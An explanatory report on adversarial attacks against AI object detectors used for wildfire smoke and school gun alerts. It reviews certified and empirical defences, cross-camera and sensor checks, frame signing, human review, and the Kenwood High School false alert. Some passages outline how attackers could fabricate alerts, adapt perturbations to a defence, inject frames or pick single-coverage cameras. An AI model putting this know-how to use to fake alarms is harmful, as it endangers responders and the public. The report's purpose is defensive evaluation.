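Such a check is poorly suited to wildfire smoke, because smoke can rise from almost any wooded slope and an attacker who wants a believable alert will put the false plume on one. It would be more useful against careless attacks that put detection boxes in a clear sky. In a school, the check can't reject a gun just for being out of place, because nearly every real gun there is out of place too.

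The region's own features might still expose a false plume, because a perturbation can raise the score without reproducing smoke's other features. The check would also add little computation, since only boxes above the confidence threshold need it. In a test with 1,000 stop signs altered to look like something else, it caught 54% when it wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean regions, and 89% when it wrongly flagged 5%. If smoke gave similar results, the 5% setting would remove most fabricated alerts but also flag one real fire in 20 as suspect. However, these attacks targeted only Faster R-CNN and were not designed to fool the check.

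### Finding and removing a patch

A visible patch has edges and textures that software can look for. *Patch removal* finds the suspicious area, covers it, often with plain black, and then runs the detector. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compares nine such methods and the two certified defences described below. Its main results concern patches that hide people from the detector.

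Without a defence, the average precision for detecting people was 30.7% across 11 detectors. The best method, NutNet, raised it to 76.5% and took 71 milliseconds per image. PAD did almost as well, at 76.1%, but needed about 30 seconds per image, which the researchers say limits its practical use. SAC was the fastest, at 44 milliseconds, and reached 60.9%.

These methods helped far less against patches that looked like natural pictures, such as a dog. For one set of these patches, the six methods' effect on precision ranged from a 6-point drop to a 10-point gain. These patches were also much weaker, leaving precision at 73.5% without any defence. The researchers found that they differed from the other patches in their overall statistics rather than in fine detail. Retraining SAC on a more varied set of patches raised its precision against an unfamiliar one from 4% to 71%.

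Software that finds and covers adversarial patches should in principle work better against patches that make a detector see a false object than against patches that hide a person, because it doesn't also have to recognise someone behind the patch. But it may miss a poster that imitates a stop sign, or a logo that a detector mistakes for one, because these can resemble natural pictures. It also has no patch to find when a faint perturbation covers the whole image.

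Patch-removal software can also introduce a new kind of error. In tests with printed patches, PAD sometimes mistook people for patches and covered them. On a wildfire camera, such software could cover a real smoke plume, and an arsonist could try to cause that error.

### Median smoothing

The defences described so far are supported only by tests, and a better attack might defeat them. A *certified* defence comes with a proof that no change to the image within a stated limit can alter the detector's output in a specified way.

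Chiang, Kumar and colleagues introduced *median smoothing* in *Detection as Regression* (2020), which they describe as the first certified defence for object detectors. The software makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, runs the detector on all of them, and takes the median of each output number. A small change to the original image shifts the noisy copies only slightly, so the new set overlaps heavily with the old one. This limits how much the share of copies scoring above any given level can change.

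If the noise has standard deviation σ and the total change is at most ε, the new median lies between two percentiles of the old outputs:

lower percentile = Φ(−ε/σ), upper percentile = Φ(ε/σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Chiang and colleagues used ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, which gives the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles.

Applying the theorem to the highest smoke score in an image gives a direct guarantee against false alerts. If more than 92.5% of the noisy copies of an empty hillside score below the threshold, no change within the limit can push the median score above it. Chiang and colleagues wanted to protect whole boxes, which is harder because the detector may return a different number of them, in a different order, for each copy. They sorted the boxes by position and grouped them by class and area so that the software compared similar boxes across copies.

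The guarantee covers fabricated boxes because the team calculated worst-case precision from the largest number of boxes that any permitted change could produce. For YOLOv3 at a high confidence threshold, dividing their recall figures by their precision figures gives this maximum per 100 real objects.

| Total change allowed | Correct boxes guaranteed | Most boxes possible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 18 |
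| 0.10 | 13 | 21 |
| 0.25 | 11 | 26 |
| 0.36 | 9 | 32 |
| 0.50 | 7 | 43 |

If the total change to an image stays within the standard limit of 0.36, an attacker could add at most about 14 boxes per 100 real objects. But changes that small are no threat anyway. Moving every value of a 640 by 640 image by four steps makes a total change 48 times the limit, which the proof doesn't cover.

Smoothing lowered the detector's average precision on unaltered images from 48.7% to 32.0%, and the guaranteed precision under attack was only 4.2%. The added noise has a standard deviation of 64 brightness steps, so the software needs a second network to remove most of it, and this process would probably erase early smoke. The detector also has to run 2,000 times for each image.

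### Guarantees that cover only hidden objects

*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) protects against patches with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered images. It runs a normal detector alongside a second network that estimates whether each part of the image contains an object. Each estimate depends on a window of only 33 by 33 pixels, so a small patch can corrupt only the estimates near it. If the second network finds an object where the detector has drawn no box, the system raises an attack warning.

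DetectorGuard's proof shows that for certain objects, no patch of a given size can prevent both a detection and a warning. It does not cover fabricated boxes. When the detector draws a box where the second network finds nothing, DetectorGuard treats the mismatch as a harmless mistake by the second network and keeps the box. This rule preserves accuracy on ordinary images, but a fabricated object can produce the same mismatch, and its box is then kept too.

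The warnings could also cause false alarms. With YOLOv4, DetectorGuard raised a false warning on 1.6% to 4.0% of ordinary images, depending on the image collection. At 1.6%, the hypothetical network of 1,000 cameras would produce about 23,000 false attack warnings a day. Smokeless hillsides might produce fewer, since they contain less to confuse the second neural network. DetectorGuard also returns no boxes for an image that triggers a warning, so an attacker could trigger warnings on purpose to occupy staff and suppress real detections.

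*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) does not use warnings. The software draws vertical and horizontal lines across the image, then covers each side of each line in turn and runs an ordinary detector on the rest. Wherever the patch is, some of these views hide all of it, and the detector can find the real object in them if enough of the object remains visible. The software then adds any new boxes to those from the full image.

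The table gives the share of real objects that no square patch covering 1% of the image could hide. Both systems used the same basic detector and were tested on everyday photographs.

| Position of the patch | DetectorGuard | ObjectSeeker |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 32.7% | 61.9% |
| Close to it | 25.1% | 49.8% |
| Over it | 12.0% | 21.5% |

ObjectSeeker lowered average precision on unaltered images only slightly, from 94.3% to 93.2%. It runs the detector many times per image, but Xiang and colleagues cut the processing time to 40 milliseconds per image with eight graphics processors and other optimisations.

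ObjectSeeker's guarantee also covers only attacks that hide objects. It keeps every box detected in the full image, including any fabricated ones, and the partly covered views can only add more. It may even be easier to trick into a false alarm than an ordinary detector, because a false box in one of those views could be enough.

Xiang and Mittal concentrate on attacks that hide objects because a driverless car that misses a pedestrian can kill someone. False alarms from patches are also hard to rule out, because the attacker can print anything on the patch, including a good photograph of a gun, which a properly working detector should report. No proof can rule out a false detection on the patch itself unless the detector also ignores real objects of that size. A guarantee could at most rule out false boxes elsewhere in the image. Faint perturbations don't pose this problem if the permitted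 change is too small to draw a convincing gun.

A fire service that bought DetectorGuard or ObjectSeeker to prevent false alarms would therefore get no guarantee against them.

### Attackers who know about the defence

Most defences look strong at first because researchers test them with attacks designed for an undefended detector. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker accounts for the defence when calculating how to alter the image. In the blurring example, an attacker who knew about the blur could set off the alert.

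*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* reports the same pattern for patch removal. Adaptive attacks easily bypassed SAC. They also bypassed LGS, which looks for abrupt changes in brightness, by using smoother patches. Zmask and Jedi were harder to bypass because they look for properties that a patch needs in order to work, so removing those properties also weakens the attack.

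PAD also remained largely effective, but this is weaker evidence of resistance because it is partly due to PAD's complexity, which makes the gradients hard to compute. The benchmark cites a 2018 paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner on this problem, "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security". An attacker may be able to replace the difficult part with a simpler approximation, or test many small changes and keep the ones that help. Random defences have a similar weakness, because an attacker can average over the randomness just as a poster's designer averages over viewing angles.

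A weak adaptive attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. Chiang and colleagues attacked their smoothed detector and reduced its recall by only 1.1%, from which they infer that it is much more robust than the proof guarantees. They may be right, but they estimated each gradient from five noisy copies, while the defence uses 2,000, and an attack that used more copies might have reduced recall further.

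A certified defence doesn't have this problem within its limits, but it may be less effective against the attacks people actually use. In the benchmark's test with one hiding patch on YOLOv3, the certified defence ObjectSeeker reached a precision of 69.2%, compared with 87.4% for NutNet.

A fair test of resistance to false alarms would start with images that contain no target and count the alerts, like the missing smoke experiment described earlier. It would also give the attacker full knowledge of the detector, the defence and the threshold. The attack should use many steps, since the one-step attack on the Amazon network hid far fewer mines than the iterative one. The testers should also increase the budget until the attack nearly always works. If the attack still fails with a very large budget, the attack itself is probably faulty.

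The same test must also measure how much early smoke the defended detector finds at that threshold, because a detector that never reports anything would pass every other part. If the defence covers up patches or issues warnings, testers should also try to make it hide a real plume or warn about an ordinary image.

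## Can other frames, cameras and sensors expose a false alert?

Software can compare a detection with other frames, other cameras and other kinds of sensor before anyone acts on it. These comparisons work well against a false detection that appears in only one frame or one video, but poorly against one that appears in everything being compared. An attacker who can alter one frame can often alter the next hundred, and two cameras may send their pictures through the same server, where an attacker could alter both. The tests below measured ordinary errors or attacks on driving systems, so none shows how well these checks would catch fabricated smoke or a fabricated gun.

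### Three detections in five frames

A *persistence rule* raises an alert only if the detector finds the target in at least N of M consecutive frames, usually in roughly the same place. Suppose the rule requires three detections in five frames, and an attack fools the detector in each frame with probability p. If success in one frame has no bearing on success in the next, the chance that the alert passes is

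P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The three terms cover exactly three, four and five successes. If success is perfectly correlated across the five frames, the attack works in all of them or none, so the alert passes with probability p.

| Success per frame | Alert after any one detection, independent frames | 3 of 5, independent frames | 3 of 5, perfectly correlated frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 0.9% | 10% |
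| 30% | 83% | 16% | 30% |
| 50% | 97% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The rule is a strong defence against an attack that works only occasionally, but it barely helps if the attack works in most frames. If the attack's success is perfectly correlated across frames, the rule adds no protection, because checking a single frame would let the attack through just as often.

Even 16% understates the attacker's chance of success if the attacker can keep trying. A turning tower camera views each hillside 30 times an hour, which makes six separate groups of five frames. The chance that at least one group passes in an hour is 66%.

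Requiring a detection to persist across frames does reduce ordinary errors. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* tested a fire and smoke detector on 49 video clips. When a detection in any frame counted as an alarm, the detector raised false alarms on 13 of the 25 harmless clips. Adding filters for confidence, size and colour, and requiring each box to persist over several consecutive frames, cut the false alarms to one, and the system still found 23 of the 24 fires. The paper credits persistence with most of the improvement, but it did not test persistence separately from the other filters. With only 25 harmless clips, the filtered system's true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20%.

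The same software reads number plates by voting across several frames, which raised the number of clips read correctly from 22 to 27 out of 33. It misread the remaining plates in almost every frame, so voting could not correct them. Fog causes the same problem because it lies in a valley for hours. *Fighting Fires from Space* (2025) notes that the smoke detector SmokeyNet, which combines two consecutive frames, still produced many false positives from clouds and haze.

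Persistence also delays alerts. A school camera that takes 30 frames a second captures three in a tenth of a second. A tower camera returns to the same hillside every two minutes, so the third detection comes at least four minutes after the first. Stopping the camera on that hillside would shorten the wait to about 20 seconds but leave the other 11 views unwatched.

The delay is worst for new fires, because their smoke is faint. In *AI4Fire*, general-purpose AI models recognised smoke in only 25% to 50% of 28 frames taken within ten minutes of a plume's appearance. If the frames were independent, such a model would have a 10% to 50% chance of raising an alert from five frames under a 3-of-5 rule, and a 76% to 97% chance if one detection were enough.

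Checking a frame for changes since an earlier one can itself cause false alarms. A detector in *AI4Fire* that did this found 92% of the smoke frames but wrongly flagged 43% of the clear ones. It flagged more clear frames as the time between the two frames grew, because landscapes also change without smoke.

### Posters, injected frames and reusable patterns

A fixed camera records a printed patch in nearly the same way in every frame. The stickers of Eykholt and colleagues worked in 25% to 79% of frames. If frames were independent, they would pass a rule requiring 3 of 5 frames 10% to 93% of the time. But failures probably cluster at particular distances and angles, and a fixed camera sees the patch from only one distance and angle. A patch that works from that position will tend to keep working until the light changes or someone walks in front of it.

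*AdvSerial* provides some evidence for this from a hiding attack. It tested printed patterns against a detector for driverless cars that combines information over time. The detector filtered out patterns whose effect varied between frames, but not one whose effect was consistent from every view.

A single injected frame is the easiest attack to stop, because it cannot satisfy a 3-of-5 rule. *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (2024) describes a tool that gets between a car's camera and the computer that analyses its pictures. The tool briefly stops the camera's transmission, sends a prepared fake frame and lets the camera resume. It could also send three fake frames, so the rule helps only if the intruder doesn't know about it or has access for just a moment.

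Reusable perturbations, such as the universal pattern of Chow and colleagues, are much harder to stop this way. *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences* (2025) applied one pattern throughout each video and consistently removed the detector's boxes, hiding the objects. The patterns of Zhang, Sun and colleagues, which create false detections instead, worked on 97.4% of driving scenes against YOLOv5. At that rate, a 3-of-5 rule would stop about one attempt in 6,000 if the frames were independent. Consecutive pictures of one hillside are not independent, because success would depend more on the hillside than on the frame. An attacker with a good surrogate model could first test the pattern on public footage and choose a camera where it works.

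A stricter rule could require the detected smoke to grow and drift, as a real plume does. A fixed pattern would probably keep its detection box in one place, so the attacker would need a series of patterns that make the box move and expand. *AD²* (2026) suggests that attacks tailored to a defence may take too much computation for practical real-time systems. This is less reassuring for a wildfire tower than for a car, because the tower allows ten seconds per frame.

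Software that follows objects between frames can also make an attack last longer. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) studied a tracker that accepts a new object after six detections in a row and drops it only after 60 frames without one. At 30 frames a second, an attacker needs a fifth of a second to fabricate an object and two seconds to erase one. If frames are independent, an attack that works in 90% of them has a 53% chance of succeeding six times in a row, and one that works in 30% has a chance below 0.1%.

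The team found an attack that needs only two or three altered frames on average. It erases the box around a real car and draws another slightly to one side. The tracker then registers the car as moving that way and can keep predicting the false path for up to two seconds. With three altered frames, the attack succeeded on nearly all of 20 driving clips. It requires an object that the camera is already tracking, so it is more relevant to a camera following a person than to one watching an empty hillside.

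Some systems remember a single detection instead of requiring it to persist across frames. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* calculated that with such a memory, the success rate for fabricating a sign can be more than 93 percentage points higher than for hiding one.

### A second camera

When two towers detect the same smoke, software can locate it by *triangulation*. Each detection gives a direction, and the smoke is where the two directions cross. If towers A and B are a distance b apart, and the smoke lies at angles α and β from the line between them, then

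distance from A = b · sin β / sin(α + β)

If towers A and B are 10 kilometres apart and see the smoke at angles of 60 and 50 degrees from the line between them, the smoke is 8.2 kilometres from A. A half-degree error in the direction measured from A moves the estimate sideways by about 70 metres.

A false box in one video gives a direction but no crossing point. If the fire is real, a second camera should show smoke somewhere along that direction. To pass this check, the attacker has to alter both videos and put the boxes in matching places. Many pairs of positions match, because two directions that converge on a map always cross somewhere. The software can reject a crossing in a lake or behind a ridge, and can check that the two lines of sight meet at the same height. A third camera makes the check much stronger, since three lines rarely meet at one point by chance.

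The videos also need separate routes to the software, because an attacker who breaks into a server that handles both can alter both. Even without an attack, fog can set off two detectors, and triangulation then gives the false alarm precise coordinates.

A second camera that rotates continuously takes up to two minutes to face the right slope, but the check takes seconds if staff or software can steer the camera.

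Many slopes may be visible to only one camera. Gonçalves and colleagues give the detection range of Portugal's CICLOPE towers as about 20 kilometres. On flat ground, 22 towers with that range would have a combined viewing area equal to the 2.7 million hectares that the network covers, but it had 144 towers in 2023. The extra towers could mean that views overlap or that hills block them, and only overlapping views provide a second picture. An attacker could study the public feeds of a network like ALERTCalifornia and look for a slope that only one camera covers.

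### Heat from the tower and from orbit

A thermal camera responds to heat, so a pattern designed for a smoke detector should have little effect on it. CICLOPE's towers carry both visible-light and infrared cameras, and comparing their pictures takes seconds. To pass that comparison, an attacker would have to alter the thermal video as well, or put a heat source within a few metres of the lens. If both video feeds share a data link, one break-in may be enough to alter them. The second neural network that Gonçalves and colleagues propose is a weaker check, because it re-examines the same picture that set off the alert.

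Thermal cameras often have nothing to detect in the first minutes of a fire. Wang and colleagues note that smoke often appears before flames and that vegetation hides smoke less than it hides flames. A smouldering fire under trees may therefore look cold to a thermal camera on a tower.

Satellites have the same difficulty on a larger scale. Weather satellites in fixed positions above the equator photograph the United States every five minutes, with infrared pixels about two kilometres across. The fire near Auburn that crews stopped at 30 feet square would have covered about 1/48,000 of one pixel. Satellites in lower orbits take sharper pictures but pass over only a few times a day. Clouds cover about half of the Earth's land at any moment and block the view of both kinds of satellite. To falsify satellite data, an attacker would have to break into the operator's data system or alter the copy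 the fire service receives.

A second source that detects nothing counts against an alert only if it would probably have detected a real fire. In the invented network from the section on costs, an attacker's 50 extra alerts a day lowered the share of real alerts to 7.2%, and sending a crew was worthwhile if that share was above 2%. The next table adds a second source that the attacker doesn't control. The detection rates in the table are also invented, and each source wrongly confirms 1% of false alerts.

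| Second source | Real fires it detects | Chance of a fire if it detects one | Chance of a fire if it detects nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 10% | 44% | 6.6% |
| Thermal camera | 60% | 82% | 3.0% |
| Second camera with a clear view | 90% | 87% | 0.8% |

On these figures, a satellite or thermal camera can confirm a fire, but its failure to detect one doesn't justify cancelling the response. Only the second camera brings the probability of a fire below 2%. On a foggy morning, that camera might detect 10% of fires instead of 90%, and an attacker can wait for such a morning.

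Sentinel-2 satellites photograph the same ground about every five days, so three detections take at least ten days, and often much longer in the cloudy Amazon. That delay matters less to a mining agency whose inspection is weeks away. An intruder would also have to alter each new image as it arrived.

### Signing frames at the camera

An operator can also check that nobody has changed the original video, without needing a second source. In *authenticated video*, the camera computes a *hash* of each frame, a short string of digits that changes completely if a single pixel changes. It then uses a secret key stored in the camera to sign the hash, the time and a frame number. The receiving computer checks the signature with a matching public key before the detector processes the frame. Without the secret key, an intruder on the video link can't produce a valid signature for an altered picture.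 The time and frame number prevent the intruder from sending an old picture again.

Signing frames at the camera would stop the frame injection described in *STOP!* and any perturbation added on the way from the camera. The attacker would then have to control the camera, the computer that checks the signatures, or the scene. Signing adds very little delay.

A signature shows that a picture came from the camera, but not that the scene is genuine. The camera will correctly sign a frame affected by a poster, a heat source or a lamp shining into the lens. It will also sign a picture that an intruder changed inside the camera before signing. If hackers used a camera's own caption function to put drawings on the screen, as may have happened in Tatarstan, those drawings could also carry a valid signature.

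The signature also has to be checked at the right point. If a server compresses the video again before the check, the picture changes and the signature fails. If the server shrinks the frame after the check, an intruder on that server can still alter what the detector receives. Older cameras may not be able to sign video. Even if signing stops an intruder from fabricating an alert, the intruder can still spoil every frame and leave the operator with no usable video.

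### What SINTRA describes and what it has measured

SINTRA is a project of companies, universities and ports in Belgium, Finland, the Netherlands and Türkiye. It is developing a shared platform to protect sites such as airports and power plants, according to *SINTRA*, published by ITEA, the European research programme that includes the project. SINTRA's *Adversarial attack prevention and mitigation report* (30 August 2026) combines several of these checks in one design.

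The design requires fire or smoke to be detected in N of M frames and tests for continuous motion in the same region, to distinguish passing glare from lasting combustion. The report doesn't give values for N or M. It argues that such rules force attackers to sustain a physical attack, but a reusable perturbation on the video link would also persist across frames, without anything physical in the scene.

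At the port of Kemi in Finland, two cameras watch the same fence from different viewpoints, alongside microphones and sensors for vibration and approach. The software uses the known camera positions to project each camera's detections onto a shared ground plane, then merges those that match. It compares appearance only to settle doubtful cases. If an attacker fabricated an intruder in one camera's video, the other camera would show that spot as empty and the vibration sensor would detect no movement in the fence. To make the evidence agree, the attacker would have to alter the second video and either shake the fence or tamper with the vibration sensor's data. The extra sensors should respond within seconds.

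A vibration sensor on a fence can be used to check a camera alert because a climber shakes the fence. A student who carries a gun quietly along a corridor causes no telltale sound or vibration, so a school has no equivalent sensor to check a camera alert there.

The report mostly presents this combination as a defence against hiding, since an intruder who fools one camera may still trigger another sensor. To catch such intruders, the system should raise an alert when any sensor responds, but to prevent false alarms, it should require sensors to agree. Suppose two independent sensors each notice 90% of intruders and raise a false alarm in 1% of quiet hours. Alerting on either one catches 99% of intruders, with false alarms in about 2% of quiet hours. Requiring both cuts false alarms to 0.01% of quiet hours but catches only 81% of intruders. SINTRA also describes a compromise, where the system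 starts an investigation when a camera reports an intruder but the radar and vibration sensors detect nothing.

The design also gives each sensor a *trust score*. The score drops sharply if the sensor shows signs of tampering, such as frozen frames, drifting calibration, a silenced microphone or repeated old signals. The platform then isolates the sensor or ignores its data.

A faint perturbation may cause none of these symptoms, because the video keeps moving and the camera stays calibrated. A score that also counted unconfirmed alerts would eventually reveal the attack. For example, an operator could divide a camera's confirmed alerts plus one by its total alerts plus two. A camera with 18 confirmed alerts out of 20 would score 86%, and 50 fabricated alerts would reduce that to 26%. But the next real alert from that camera would then count for less, which may be what the attacker wants.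 An attacker could also freeze or blind an uncompromised second camera so that the platform ignores the picture that contradicts the false alert.

All of this describes a design. The report contains no counts of false alarms with and without the checks, attack success rates or measured delays. SINTRA's *Robust and resilience of AI systems report* (2026) quotes accuracy figures from other teams' systems, and acknowledges that testing against sensor spoofing and coordinated attacks on several sensors lags behind other progress. ITEA gives a target of cutting the average false alarm rate from 80% to 30% and the share of missed threats from 60% to 20%. ITEA (2025) reported promising results from the project's field laboratory, but round-the-clock testing of the full platform was still to come. The project runs until August 2027. Those tests are meant to involve actual criminal activity, which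 may not include anyone fabricating detections.

### Muting a suspect camera

Isolating a camera stops a flood of false alerts immediately but leaves its area unwatched unless another camera covers it. In the invented network, a camera that sets off an alert every minute creates 48 hours of checking a day, which costs $2,400 at $50 an hour. Five fires a day across 1,000 cameras means one fire per camera every 200 days. If an early response to a fire saves $500,000, isolating one camera for a day costs $2,500 on average. The two costs are almost equal, but the flood also delays alerts from the other 999 cameras, so isolating the camera looks like the better choice.

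That average doesn't apply if the attacker chose the camera for a reason. If there is a 10% chance that the flood of alerts is cover for arson on that slope, muting the camera for a day costs $50,000. The operator then has good reason to find a replacement before muting it.

Muting repeated alerts does less harm when it covers only part of the camera's view. The video surveillance framework with the 49 test clips suppresses repeated alerts only from the same location, so the rest of the view can still trigger alerts. An attacker could get around this by moving the false detection box.

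SINTRA proposes raising the confidence threshold when data look suspicious, or switching to a simpler backup model. The higher threshold would also suppress alerts for faint smoke. A backup that detects sudden changes in brightness, as CICLOPE's original rule did, might still detect a plume without being triggered by a perturbation of a few brightness steps, but it would produce more ordinary false alarms.

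The operator can also mute the alerts but keep the video on a screen, because people can still use a faintly perturbed picture. A ten-second look every ten minutes takes 24 minutes a day. However, unless the video is signed, an intruder who controls the link could show an old picture of an empty hillside. On a dangerous day, a neighbouring camera with its own data link or a lookout on the ground would be a safer replacement.

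## Do human reviewers stop false alarms before anyone is sent?

A reviewer who looks carefully at a slightly altered picture should cancel the alert, because the picture still shows an empty hillside or an empty hand. Review is less reliable when the picture is ambiguous, and it fails if the cancellation doesn't reach everyone who can call for a response. At Kenwood High School, near Baltimore, officials took less than two minutes to cancel a false gun alert that no attacker had caused, but armed police arrived 17 minutes after the cancellation.

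### What a faint pattern does to a person

A fainter perturbation is harder to notice, but it gives the reviewer less reason to believe that anything is there. Such patterns can still influence people, though. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues showed people photographs for less than a tenth of a second and made them choose between two labels. Some photographs matched neither label, but the researchers had altered them to make image classifiers report one of the two. People chose that label more often than in a comparison test.

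Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit in *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception* (2023). They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered toward the named category more often than chance would predict, even when no brightness value had changed by more than 2 steps out of 255.

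But both experiments forced people to choose. Someone who says that one picture of a vase looks slightly more like a cat than another doesn't believe there is a cat in it. A reviewer can zoom in or open another frame, and can then answer that nothing is there. The effect would matter mainly in a picture that already looks a little like smoke or a gun.

Reviewers can also stop ordinary false alarms. Operators did so in the Australian fire camera trial, but they dismissed alerts for real fires too.

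### When the machine seems to know better

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task. All the volunteers had instruments that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, volunteers with the aid noticed the event about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the instruments contradicted the aid's recommendation, volunteers with the aid followed it about 65% of the time.

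Experience doesn't necessarily prevent people from acting on a false alarm. In *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline pilots in a simulator a false message about an engine fire. The other instruments showed no fire, but the pilots shut the engine down. About two thirds of them later remembered at least one other sign of a fire that had not been there.

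A false smoke alert puts a reviewer in a similar position. The red box shows where to look and suggests what to look for, so the reviewer can mistake a thin streak of haze inside it for smoke. But reviewers probably trust the software less than pilots trust a fire warning, because reviewers see false alerts every day and a pilot's fire warning is almost always serious.

Frequent false alerts may instead make reviewers too quick to cancel. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for a target object in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Similarly, reviewers who expect alerts to be false may stop fabricated ones but also dismiss real fires, and fatigue may make this worse late in a shift.

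A school reviewer has a strong reason not to dismiss alerts out of habit, because cancelling one about a real gun could get people killed. If the object in a student's hand is only a few blurred pixels, forwarding the picture to someone else can seem safest. The next person may then assume that the first reviewer saw a gun.

Time pressure limits what a reviewer can check. A school reviewer may have to decide from a single frame, and Cal Fire may send engines before the review is over.

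### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

On the evening of Monday 20 October 2025, four students were waiting outside Kenwood High School for a ride home after football practice, eating crisps their coach had given them. Omnilert's software flagged the object in the hand of one student, 16-year-old Taki Allen, as a possible gun.

The software's alerts go first to Omnilert's own monitoring staff, according to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026). They forwarded this one to the school district's safety department, which decides whether an alert is valid and notifies the police if it is. Principals and other staff also receive alerts and cancellations, but only for their information. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes this procedure and gives the following times.

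| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's alert goes out for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, who calls the local police precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrives |

A school resource officer is a police officer assigned to a school. This one called the precinct because the school day was over.

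The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the picture. According to The Baltimore Banner, she told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to reach the safety staff and speaking to police, who told her officers had already cleared the school grounds.

The officers who drove to the school were responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". The software had given a probability, and three officials had looked at the picture and rejected the alert, but the information that reached the officers included neither the uncertainty nor the rejection.

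According to the students' lawsuit, as summarised in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), at least six police cars then pulled up, and several officers had their guns drawn. The officers ordered the students to their knees, handcuffed all four, searched them and found no weapon. One officer explained, "It's the Omnilert."

### When more reviewers make things worse

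Several people handled the Kenwood alert after the software raised it, and three correctly cancelled it. How reviewers' decisions combine therefore matters more than how many people review an alert.

Suppose two reviewers each wrongly accept 5% of false alerts, and their mistakes are independent. If both have to agree before anyone calls the police, 0.25% of false alerts get through, compared with almost 10% if either can call alone. The mistakes won't be fully independent if both people look at the same blurred picture, so the benefit of requiring agreement is smaller in practice.

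Officially, Baltimore County left the decision to its safety department. But 15 people received the Kenwood notification, five from the school system and ten from the police, and any of them could have called someone about it. If the three officials who cancelled the alert were among the 15, the other 12 could have acted on it without noticing the cancellation.

The chance that any one person makes this mistake may be tiny, but suppose it is 1 in 100,000 and the system sends each of 5,000 alerts to 12 people who could make it. That creates 60,000 opportunities for the mistake and a 45% chance that at least one cancelled alert leads to a police response. These numbers are invented, but the district had sent thousands of alerts since 2023.

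The same calculation helps an attacker. A fabricated alert can send police to a school if it convinces one recipient who looks at a small picture on a phone and knows whom to call, even if it wouldn't convince the most careful reviewer.

### The inspector general's findings

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after several complaints about the system. In a report released in November 2025 and covered by the Banner, the office concluded that the software reacted to both the bag and the position and angle of the student's hand, which held an unidentified item that extended slightly beyond the fingers. An Omnilert spokesperson also blamed the lighting on the bag. When police showed Allen the picture, he disagreed that the bag looked like a gun.

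The explanations are compatible because a detector scores the whole region inside a box, including the hand, the object and the reflections. Either way, the region contained no gun. Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy* reported that Omnilert called the alert a "false positive" but maintained that the system had responded as designed.

The investigators also looked at how people missed the cancellation. Someone who enlarges the picture on a phone can overlook the later text that cancels the alert. The investigators recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. They told the district to reconsider how many people receive alerts, and to train its executives and the police twice a year.

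The district said it had given administrators in-person training before the system went live, but the investigators couldn't confirm this because the district had no attendance records. They also found that it had provided no individual training. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the investigators' finding that the school system loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved. A cancellation in the school's software may then have no effect on officers already on their way.

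Allen is Black, and his family suspects that race played a part. The inspector general found no evidence of bias and noted that the software analyses objects, not a person's race or gender. That is weak evidence against bias, because a detector can ignore race and still make more mistakes with some people, for example if a dark object is harder to make out against dark skin. Comparing false alert rates for different groups would be more informative, but it wouldn't show whether the people who handled the alert treated the students differently, which Allen's grandfather has also questioned.

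### Does "under 1%" mean that 99% were mistakes?

Matthews reports that, according to the inspector general, Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software initially flagged. The inspector general also reported that fewer than 1% of the alerts Omnilert forwarded to the school system between November 2023 and November 2025 required anyone to notify the police.

If both percentages describe the same alerts, about 1,000 of every 25,000 initial detections reached the schools, and fewer than 10 of those 1,000 needed the police. So the vendor's filter removes most of the false detections, but school staff still receive at least 99 alerts that don't need police for each one that does.

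In their lawsuit, the students describe more than 99% of the alerts as false positives. But an alert can be correct and still not need the police. Some alerts showed replica weapons, and others showed objects that deserved a closer look. As a hypothetical example, if 200 of every 1,000 alerts showed a toy or replica gun, the software would have recognised the shape of a gun in about a fifth of its alerts, even though fewer than 1% needed the police. The example uses an invented number because the published percentages don't separate replicas from objects such as crisp packets.

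The figures also don't show how many real guns the system missed. In May 2026 a student injured in a shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville sued Omnilert, alleging that its system was running but failed to detect the gunman's pistol before he fired. The court has not yet ruled. A filter that removes 96% of detections is useful only if it rarely removes a real gun, and measuring that requires tests with real guns in front of the cameras.

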